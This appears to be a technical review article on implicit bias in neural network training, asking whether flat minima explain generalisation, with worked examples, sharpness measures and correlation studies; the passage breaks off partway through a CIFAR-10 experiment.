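# What training selects: the width of minima, generalisation and the structure of learned functions

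## Many solutions fit the data, and the optimiser picks one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier, for instance, turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each possible label. Training searches for parameter values that make the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. Networks often have more parameters than training examples, and then many settings, called interpolating solutions, fit every example exactly but give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. Training ends at one of these solutions. Implicit bias (or implicit regularisation) is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, with no explicit penalty in the objective to separate them.

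For years the leading explanation of this tendency was that training favours solutions around which the loss rises slowly, and that such solutions predict new data better. This is called the flat-minima hypothesis.

### Training and the shape of a minimum

The training loss, L(w), measures how badly the network with parameters w fits the training examples. Test error measures the network's mistakes on new examples from the same source, and a network generalises well when that error is low.

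Gradient descent is the basic training method. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss along each parameter, and every step moves the parameters a little way downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of randomly drawn examples. The number of examples is the batch size, and smaller batches make the steps noisier. An optimiser is any update rule of this kind.

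*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into four parts: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss to minimise) and the learning rule, which includes the optimiser, its settings and the starting point. Researchers can inspect all four completely, but the parts interact in such complicated ways that practitioners still rely on methods found largely by trial and error. Implicit bias is chiefly what the learning rule contributes when the other three parts stay the same.

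A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. A small move d away from it raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature along the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. A minimum is sharp when these two numbers are large, and wide, or flat, when they are small. If the largest eigenvalue is 2, a move of 0.1 along the steepest direction raises the loss by about 0.01; if it is 200, a move of only 0.01 raises it by the same amount.

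"Width" can also mean network width, the number of units in a layer, which is set by the architecture before training starts. The width of a minimum describes the loss around one particular setting of the parameters, so a wide network can still end up in a sharp minimum.

### Networks that can memorise

Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of prediction from samples, explained generalisation without referring to the optimiser. Its central quantity is capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if the class has low enough capacity for the size of the sample, then with high probability training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. Training error is then a fair guide to performance on new data, whichever function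 the algorithm returns.

Networks with over a million parameters, trained on 50,000 images, are hard to reconcile with this account. It could still hold if training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express, since the effective capacity would then be low.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the true labels of the training images with random ones. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can fit the training set only by memorising it. They left the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, without weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) or data augmentation (extra training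 images made by random cropping and similar changes).

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

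The Inception network's training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by about 14 points on the true labels and by 90 points on the random ones, where test accuracy is at the chance level of 10 per cent. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels without retuning. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were corrupted, they still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily as the corruption grew, so a network can learn whatever signal remains and memorise the rest.

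The random-label experiment rules out limited effective capacity as an explanation. If training could reach only a restricted set of functions, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the random labels would have produced a high training error. A capacity measure that depends only on the class of functions has the same value for real and random labels, so it cannot explain why one network generalises and the other does not. Rademacher complexity, a common measure, is the average success of a class at matching random labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and the value is near 1, which makes the resulting guarantee vacuous. Uniform stability, which measures how much a learned function can change when one training example changes, also takes no account of the labels, so it cannot explain the difference either.

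Explicit regularisation does not explain why networks generalise either. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay and augmentation together raised the small Inception network's accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Regularisers mattered much more on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent without them, but that is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

These experiments rule out some explanations of generalisation, but they do not show that the optimiser is responsible. For instance, most parameter settings that fit real data may generalise well anyway, which is the volume hypothesis. Still, the experiments raised the question of which of these settings an optimiser reaches, and Zhang and colleagues studied it in linear models, where it can be answered with algebra.

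### One example, two optimisers

Take a linear model with two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example: input x = (1, 3), answer y = 10. With squared error the training loss is

L(w) = ½(w₁ + 3w₂ − 10)²

Every point on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 10 brings it to zero.

Gradient descent starts at (0, 0). The gradient is the prediction error multiplied by (1, 3), so each step moves the weights along (1, 3) and they always have the form (c, 3c). The prediction is 10c, which is right when c = 1. With a step size of 0.05, the remaining distance halves at every step, and the weights approach (1, 3).

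Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Both entries are negative at the start, so both weights rise together and share a single value, c. The prediction is then 4c, which is right when c = 2.5. Five steps of 0.5 bring the weights to (2.5, 2.5), where the gradient is zero and training stops.

Both solutions fit the example exactly, and they are equally sharp because the Hessian of this loss does not depend on w. It has rows (1, 3) and (3, 9), trace 10, and eigenvalues 10 and 0. Zhang and colleagues note that in linear models generally, all exact fits share one Hessian, so we cannot use curvature to tell a good fit from a bad one. Yet the two solutions differ on new inputs. For (1, 0), the gradient-descent solution predicts 1 and the sign-descent solution predicts 2.5.

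Sign descent stands in here for widely used adaptive optimisers such as Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp. These methods divide each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients, which evens out the steps across weights. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved that all three methods, starting from zero, reach an exact fit whose weights are equal in size and match the signs of Xᵀy (the inputs weighted by their answers), if such a fit exists. In the example, Xᵀy is (10, 30), so both weights are positive and the fit is again (2.5, 2.5).

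Gradient descent reaches (1, 3) because it is the exact fit closest to the starting point in ordinary distance. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that gradient descent always reaches the closest exact fit for linear models with squared error, provided that training converges to an exact fit. Neither step size nor batch size affects the end point. Momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next, does not affect it either if training starts at zero. Sign descent reaches the exact fit whose largest weight is smallest. That description does not hold for every problem, since Gunasekar and colleagues also found that the end point of related methods can depend on the step size.

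The solution that training finds also depends on how the model is parameterised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) analyses gradient descent on a linear model in which each weight is the square of a trained parameter. When these parameters start very small and positive, gradient descent approaches the non-negative fit with the smallest sum of weights. In the example, that fit is (0, 10/3), which predicts 0 for the input (1, 0).

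Which solution generalises better depends on the correct weights. Suppose that these also lie on the line of exact fits. Gradient descent then has the smaller error on (1, 0) if the correct answer is below 1.75, halfway between the two predictions, and sign descent does if it is above. The same solution also has the smaller error on every other new input where the two disagree, because all exact fits differ along a single direction. The training example does not determine whether the correct answer for (1, 0) is above or below 1.75.

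Wilson and colleagues drew the general conclusion that adaptive methods generalise worse than gradient descent. They built a classification problem in which one feature gives the label, two features are constant, and each of the others appears in only one training example. Adaptive methods give the constant features as much weight as the useful one, so they classify every new example as positive. Gradient descent makes no errors unless negative examples outnumber positive ones by three to one or more. SGD also generalised better in their experiments with deep networks.

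Even for linear models, gradient descent does not always generalise better than adaptive methods. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) contains problems where gradient descent puts every new example in one class, while adaptive methods classify most of them correctly. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) identifies part of the reason. When labels are free of noise, plain gradient descent generalises better if the true signal is spread evenly over the input features. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by a measure of local geometry, does better if the signal lies in directions along which the inputs vary little.

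Label noise can also change the ranking. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, compared exact fits when only 30 per cent of the true weights are nonzero. The fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights should suit this case, since it tends to set weights to zero. With little noise, it beat the minimum-distance fit of gradient descent over part of the range they examined, but with more noise it did much worse.

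### Three questions

Arguments about implicit bias often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

1. Which property of a solution does the optimiser favour?
2. Does that property lower test error?
3. What else does the optimiser change in the learned function?

In the linear example, we can derive which property each optimiser favours using algebra, without reference to sharpness. Such a derivation is rarely possible for deep networks, but *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (2020) shows that adaptive methods and gradient descent can also reach different minima in heavily overparameterised networks.

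An optimiser's bias can be strong and provable without reducing test error. Zhao warns against reading "implicit regularisation" as a promise of good generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The minimum-norm fit to the raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 but cut the error to 0.6 per cent. Sterkenburg and colleagues question the common use of Occam's razor to explain why training's preference for "simple" solutions, meaning smooth ones or ones with small norm, should help. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Some guarantees do apply to individual networks, but they are tight only if the data suit an assumption made in advance. The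 flat-minima hypothesis needs the same scrutiny, because evidence that SGD reaches wide minima does not establish that they generalise.

The remaining question concerns function structure, meaning how a learned function depends on its inputs and how the network computes it. This includes which features the network uses (the quantities it extracts from an input on the way to a prediction), how many it uses, how smooth the function is and how it responds to unusual inputs. Test error can miss all of this. In the linear example, if all test inputs lie close to the direction (1, 3), the two solutions make similar predictions. For (1.1, 3) they predict 10.1 and 10.25, and modest noise in the answers would hide the difference. Yet one solution gives the first coordinate two and a half times as much weight as the other does, and the difference would be obvious on an input like (1, 0).

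*Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, argues that when data carry little signal, the optimiser determines which of many near-optimal functions training selects, even when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers should use such effects deliberately, designing optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed.

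## Large-batch training and the rescaled network

Work on the link between width and generalisation began with a training method designed to find wide minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented it in 1994 in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, but later work usually cites their longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997).

### Wide minima as short descriptions

They reasoned from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Suppose that a weight can lie anywhere in a range 16 units wide. If the network works as long as the weight falls in the right interval of width 1, there are 16 intervals and specifying one takes 4 bits. If the interval has to be 1/16 wide, there are 256 of them and specifying one takes 8 bits. At a wide minimum, many weights can be specified coarsely, so the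 network has a short description and, by this principle, should overfit less.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a penalty. Let Δᵢ be the distance that weight i can move in either direction, while all the other weights move within their own limits, before the training error exceeds a tolerated level. These distances define a box around the current weights. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed to specify the weights is

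B = −Σ log Δᵢ

and the method minimises the training error plus λB, where λ sets the price of a bit.

In one experiment, networks were trained on 200 noisy examples to classify points in the plane by whether the first coordinate was above zero. The noise makes an error rate of 9.27 per cent unavoidable. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way exceeded this floor by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points. Ten others, with equivalent starting weights but trained by flat minimum search, exceeded it by at most 0.25 points. The networks in the second group ended with a single active hidden unit that used only the first coordinate, which is all the task requires.

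Flat minimum search also changed which features a network learned. In *Source Separation as a By-Product of Regularization* (1998), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained a network to reproduce small images containing noisy horizontal and vertical bars from a set of ten. The method switched off 15 of the 25 hidden units, and the remaining ten matched the ten bars. Width alone may not explain this result, because one term of the penalty directly discourages hidden units from having similar effects on the output.

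All these networks were trained with an explicit penalty that favoured wide minima. Separate evidence was needed for the claim that ordinary training finds wide minima without such a penalty, and generalises well because they are wide.

### Small and large batches

The best-known evidence comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Large batches let many processors share the work of each step, but practitioners had noticed that they tend to produce less accurate networks. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They used the Adam optimiser for both, repeated each run from five random starting points, and continued until the loss stopped improving.

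Computing Hessian eigenvalues was too expensive, so they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. Each weight wᵢ could move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), and they defined sharpness as

100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

When the loss at the solution is close to zero, a sharpness of 100 means the loss can rise by about 1 inside the box. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent and mean sharpness for ε = 0.001. TIMIT is a set of speech recordings, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

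| Network | Data | Large batch | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST | 6,000 | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, 7 hidden layers | TIMIT | about 72,000 | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
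| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training with large batches lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 points compared with small batches, and the minima it found were 9 to 223 times as sharp. They were still 12 to 84 times as sharp when sharpness was measured over only 100 randomly chosen directions. The loss was steep in only about 5 per cent of the dimensions and fairly flat in most others.

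Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to gradient noise, which in small-batch training can push the weights out of a narrow basin but not a wide one, whereas a large-batch run stays in whichever basin it first enters. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from every saved point. Runs that started from the first few epochs ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, while later starts led to flatter minima with better accuracy, apparently because the small-batch phase had already reached a wide basin.

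This experiment shows that sharpness and test error move together when the batch size changes, but not whether one causes the other. Some of the paper's results count against a simple causal link. On CIFAR-10, the deep network's large-batch minima were 107 times as sharp as its small-batch minima, compared with 25 times for the shallow network, yet the deep network lost less accuracy. Data augmentation nearly closed the accuracy gap on the four image networks, and on two of them large-batch training gave the higher accuracy. The large-batch minima found with augmentation were still 3 to 54 times as sharp as the small-batch minima found without it. Another remedy, which made fuller use of each batch before moving on, raised large-batch accuracy on TIMIT from 59.45 to 61.94 per cent while sharpness tripled to 928.

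*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) instead attributed the accuracy gap to large batches allowing too few updates. On MNIST, a batch of a tenth of the data allows only ten updates per epoch, compared with over 200 for batches of 256. Adjusting the number of updates closed the gap. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) also reports that ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images lost no accuracy when the learning rate was increased in proportion to the batch size, with a gradual warm-up.

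### One function, many sharpnesses

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made the more basic objection that sharpness depends on how the weights express a function, and many settings of the weights can express the same function. Their argument uses the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), a standard building block of deep networks. For any positive α, relu(αz) = α relu(z). If we multiply the weights entering a hidden layer by α and divide the weights leaving it by α, the network's outputs stay the same.

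The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = a · relu(wx)

If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then L = ½(aw − 1)² for positive w. Every point on the curve aw = 1 with positive w fits the example exactly and gives the same function, relu(x). With the weights in the order (a, w), the Hessian at these points has rows (w², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are a² + w² and 0, so its trace is a² + w².

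The trace is 2 at a = w = 1 and 100.01 at a = 0.1, w = 10. Increasing a by 0.1 raises the prediction from 1 to 1.1 at the first point, for a loss of 0.005, and from 1 to 2 at the second, for a loss of 0.5. Before this change, the two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error on any data set. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) describes the same landscape for two multiplied weights, with flat minima near (1, 1) and sharp minima near the axes.

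Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in ReLU networks of any size, and that it affects each of the usual definitions of width.

- **Curvature.** Rescaling by α divides the first-layer block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second-layer block by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue and trace exceed any chosen number. In deeper networks rescaling can inflate many eigenvalues at once.
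- **Highest loss nearby.** We can shrink the first layer until its weights are no longer than the search radius. The search region then includes a network whose first layer is zero and whose output is constant, so the highest loss in the region is at least that of the best constant prediction.
- **Volume of the low-loss region.** This volume is infinite at every minimum, because the region extends along all the rescaled versions of the network. In the example it is the strip around the curve aw = 1, which has infinite area. By this definition all minima are equally flat.

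The measures computed in the earlier papers are somewhat more robust in the example. The box used by Keskar and colleagues grows with the weights, so by this measure the second point is about nine times as sharp as the first for ε = 0.001, while its trace is fifty times as large. That sharpness ratio still grows without limit as a shrinks. The bit count of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber does not change, because a needs ten times the precision and w needs a tenth. These effects cancel only because each layer has one weight. When the layers differ in size, the bit count depends on α. Dinh and colleagues could not use rescaling to construct a similar failure for the version of the Keskar measure that searches random directions.

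Dinh and colleagues also allowed a change of coordinates. Weight normalisation, a common technique, replaces a weight vector by s · v/‖v‖, where s sets its length and v only its direction. The length of v then has no effect on the function, but doubling it divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Every minimum therefore has equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as we like in these directions, and sharpness measured in random directions can be made arbitrarily low. They expected batch normalisation, which standardises the inputs to each layer, to behave in much the same way. All six networks in the large-batch experiments used batch normalisation.

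### What the rescaling argument proves

The argument proves that a sharp minimum can represent a function that generalises well, which refutes the unqualified claim that sharp minima generalise badly. It also means that ranking minima by their raw Hessians does not necessarily rank the functions they represent.

Dinh and colleagues constructed sharp minima by rescaling existing ones, which does not prove that training finds them. Gradient descent may be unable to stay at such points, because with step size η it can settle only where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η. For η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which the minimum at (1, 1) satisfies and the one at (0.1, 10) does not. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows gradient descent leaving a sharp minimum and moving along the valley of exact fits until it reaches a flat enough point. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*,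 Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found sharp minima that generalise well, but their volumes are so small that training is unlikely to reach them.

The rescaling argument also does not prove that wide minima generalise badly. Rescaling cannot lower the trace without limit. In the example, a² + 1/a² is never less than 2, the value it takes at a = 1. A plain ReLU network that has memorised its data might therefore have no flat version. With weight normalisation, however, functions that generalise badly have flat versions too, though training may not reach them. Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. They concluded that a claim about flatness has to specify the parameterisation.

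### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

One reply is to redefine width so that equivalent networks have the same width. Several definitions use the Fisher information matrix, G, which measures how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change with the weights. The Fisher–Rao norm is the square root of θᵀGθ, where θ is the vector of weights. It measures the size of the weights by their effect on predictions and does not directly use the curvature of the loss. In the example, if we treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, G has the same entries as the Hessian. Then θᵀGθ = (2aw)² = 4 at both points, so the norm is 2.

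Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the curvature in one chosen layer by the size of that layer's weights. Let θₛ be the weights entering unit s, and Hₛₜ the block of the Hessian that pairs units s and t. The measure is

Σₛ,ₜ (θₛ · θₜ) tr(Hₛₜ)

where small values mean a flat minimum. For the outer weight in the example this is a²w² = 1, whatever the scaling. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, used the measure to study small input changes designed to cause mistakes. They proved that flatness gives robustness locally but not globally.

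Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, proposed dividing the Hessian by the Fisher matrix:

S = tr(G⁻¹H)

Under a smooth change of coordinates with Jacobian J, H and G at a minimum both become J⁻ᵀ(·)J⁻¹. The factors of J cancel inside the trace, so S keeps its value. But the proof requires G to have an inverse, and rescaling creates directions in which predictions do not change, where G is zero. In the example G has determinant a²w² − 1 = 0, so S is undefined. If we ignored the zero direction, S would be 1, because H and G are equal here and one direction remains. The same thing happens at any exact fit under squared error if we average G over the training inputs. S is then the number of directions that affect the predictions, and it does not measure steepness.

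In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of the two matrices and add a small constant to G's entries to avoid division by zero. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, the two points in the example score 1.98 and 1.50.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, avoids the zero directions by treating all equivalent networks as one point in a smaller space, called a quotient. The trace of the Hessian in that space is the quotient flatness. In the example, the only remaining coordinate is the product p = aw, so the loss is ½(p − 1)² and its curvature is 1. For exact fits under squared error, quotient flatness equals the squared gradient of the network's output in the quotient space, averaged over the training examples. Miyagawa proved that, under further assumptions, a low value limits how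 sharply the output can respond to changes in the training inputs. If SGD with batch size B and step size η is stable near a solution, meaning that a small displacement does not grow on average in one step, quotient flatness there is at most 2B/η. SGD with small batches and large steps can therefore be stable only near flatter solutions, which agrees with what Keskar and colleagues observed.

Removing the symmetries gives equivalent networks the same value, but that value still depends on how we choose to measure distance in the quotient space. In the example, using 2p instead of p as the coordinate reduces the curvature from 1 to ¼.

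Networks also have symmetries other than rescaling. A classifier turns one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows that a sharpness estimate based on the size of the output weights changes under such a shift. If training penalises this estimate, two networks with identical predictions can receive updates that change their predictions differently.

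Even without symmetry, the Hessian can miss differences in width. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) gives a function whose minima form a line and all have a largest curvature of 2, although the function's fourth-order growth suggests that only one of them is flat. The paper argues that calling a global minimum of an overparameterised ReLU network flat currently has "no meaning", and it proposes a new definition of flatness.

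### Compression or coincidence

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends the link between flatness and generalisation without claiming that the Hessian is invariant to reparameterisation. Wilson notes that SGD and weight penalties also depend on the parameterisation, and that it is easy to construct flatter solutions that do not generalise better. But the link has a plausible mechanism, because flatter solutions are more compressible, and compressible solutions have better generalisation guarantees.

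The guarantee is a modern relative of the description-length argument. Suppose that a coding scheme fixed in advance describes the trained network in C bits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error, and one that compresses to 1,000 bits at most 8 points above. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Wilson cites a model with millions of parameters for which a bound of this family gives an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

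The rescaling argument does not affect this bound, because C depends on the shortest description that the code allows. If a network is sharp only because someone rescaled it, a good code can undo the rescaling first. A wide minimum is one way to obtain a short description, but a sharp minimum may have one too. Width therefore helps explain generalisation only indirectly. A flat solution can come with a guarantee because it has a short description, but sharpness alone is a poor predictor of how well a network generalises.

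*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a preprint from May 2026, rejects even this role. It starts from the same observation as Dinh and colleagues, that reparameterisation can inflate the Hessian a hundredfold without altering a prediction, and concludes that the geometry of weight space "cannot be the cause of anything". The preprint replaces this geometry with "weakness", the volume of possible completions compatible with the learned function. Weakness is a property of what the network does, so reparameterisation cannot change it. The preprint proves that preferring weakness is the best worst-case strategy under a symmetry assumption about future tasks, and argues that bounds of the kind Wilson uses work because they correlate with weakness.

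The conclusion about causes is stronger than the premise allows. Rescaling a network changes its raw sharpness but not its test error, so raw sharpness alone cannot determine test error, though a measure unaffected by rescaling still could.

The preprint also reports that the accuracy difference between batch sizes on MNIST shrinks from 1.6 per cent with 2,000 training examples to 0.02 per cent with 60,000. It argues that a quantity is a confounder if its predictive power depends on the amount of data. But solutions can differ less when there is more data, so the effect of a real cause could shrink in the same way.

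Across 100 MNIST networks with identical architecture and training, generalisation correlated more strongly with weakness (0.374) than with sharpness (−0.226), though a correlation of 0.374 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The negative correlation for sharpness is consistent with the flat-minima hypothesis. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the correlation for weakness was 0.384.

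## Does sharpness track test error across trained networks?

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp minima can generalise well, but they constructed those minima by rescaling a network's weights. Their result leaves open whether sharpness predicts test error among networks produced by ordinary training. In a correlation study, researchers train many networks with different settings, measure the sharpness and test error of each, and check whether the two rise together.

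The usual summary is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper one has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. A τ of 1 means that sharpness ranks every pair correctly, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and 0.3 means that it ranks 65 per cent of pairs correctly.

### From small networks to transformers

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes how the evidence developed. Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared many candidate measures on a large set of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation, and the study became a standard argument for flat minima. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that its protocol can hide failures. For instance,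 a measure might rank networks correctly when the learning rate varies and wrongly when the network width varies, but still score well on average. They wanted a measure to work under all training conditions, including the one where it performs worst.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested larger and more modern networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In most of their main experiments, each weight could change by up to 0.2 per cent, and sharpness was the largest rise in training loss these changes could cause. Unlike the box Keskar and colleagues used, the limit on each weight has no added constant, so rescaling a network does not change its sharpness.

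The table summarises their main experiments. Vision transformers are image networks that split a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. CLIP is a model pre-trained on images with captions, and BERT is a pre-trained language model. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network by lowering the highest loss within a small radius of the current weights.

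| Networks | What varied | Link between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP networks, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training time, weight decay, augmentation and others | No useful link on ImageNet, negative on shifted data |
| 50 BERT networks fine-tuned on a language task | Random seed only | τ no higher than 0.04 |
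| 200 ResNet-18 networks, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation, mixup | Strong within groups, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| 200 vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | The same | Not strongly positive even within groups, and as low as −0.68 |

They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least for the flattest networks to generalise well, even if some sharp ones did too. They found neither in any of these settings. The BERT result is striking because the networks performed so differently on shifted data, which are test data that differ systematically from the training data. Their error on one shifted test ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, yet sharpness did not separate the good networks from the bad.

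Among the CLIP networks, sharper ones did better on drawings, sketches and unusually hard photographs, probably because of the learning rate. High rates led to flatter minima, but they also moved the network further from its pre-trained features. Those features came from a much larger data set and worked better on unfamiliar images. When researchers train ResNets from scratch, though, a high learning rate often helps. Sharpness varied with the learning rate in both cases, so its link with test error depended on whether a high rate was useful.

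One definition of sharpness cannot suit every problem, as a small example from Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrates. They took a linear model in which each weight is the product of two trained parameters. With a suitable search region and a simplifying assumption about the inputs, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute weight. Weights of (1, 3) are therefore flatter than (2.5, 2.5) on the average measure (4 against 5) but sharper on the worst-case measure (3 against 2.5). The sum is the better guide to test loss when most of the true weights are zero, and the largest weight is better when the true weights are all of similar size. Across 200 such models, even the better-suited measure had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

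### Sharper minima with no test errors

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) propose that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned rather than how well it generalises. On their account, a function with a tight or intricate decision boundary (the line where the predicted class changes) needs more precisely set weights and so has a sharper minimum.

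Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks on 100 points arranged in two concentric circles, one for each class. Networks that memorised randomised labels ended at sharper minima than networks trained on the true labels, as earlier work had found. The researchers then kept the true labels and enlarged the inner circle, up to 0.9 times the radius of the outer one, training 100 networks at each setting. All of these networks classified every training and test point correctly, but sharpness rose as the circles drew closer, so sharpness can vary while test error stays at zero. The rise appeared in both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness (a high value of either means a sharp minimum, despite the second one's name).

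The experiment does not isolate the boundary, however, because all of these networks trained for the same 300 epochs. A classifier with one weight shows what else may have changed. It gives an input x the score wx and converts the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If the classes lie at x = m and x = −m, the correct class has a score of z = wm at both points. The curvature of the loss is m²p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the correct class, and relative flatness multiplies this by w²:

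w² · m²p(1 − p) = z²p(1 − p)

The distance m now affects relative flatness only through the score z. Relative flatness is 0.42 at z = 2, 0.17 at z = 5 and 0.005 at z = 10. Gradient descent raises the score more slowly when the classes are close, so after equal training the closer classes have a lower score and, once z exceeds about 2.4, a higher relative flatness. Part of the effect in the circles experiment could therefore come from lower confidence. Separating the effect of confidence from that of distance would require training the networks to equal confidence.

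A regression experiment in the same paper is harder to interpret. Mason-Williams and colleagues fitted networks to standard functions of two variables and compared them at a target training loss of 300. Networks fitted to the Rosenbrock function, which has a steep curved valley, were much sharper than those fitted to the Sphere, x² + y². Over the range of inputs they used, the Rosenbrock function reaches about 24,800 and the Sphere 24.5. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of about 93 on the Sphere, so it meets the target without learning anything. Sharpness also differed between functions at lower targets, down to a loss of 1, but the Rosenbrock networks never reached a loss as low as 100.

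### Regularised networks on CIFAR-10

The paper's largest experiment used ResNet-18 and VGG19, two convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image). For each architecture, Mason-Williams and colleagues ran every combination of six training conditions, two batch sizes and two learning rates from ten random seeds, which gave 240 minima. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order across conditions, so the differences between them come from the training condition.

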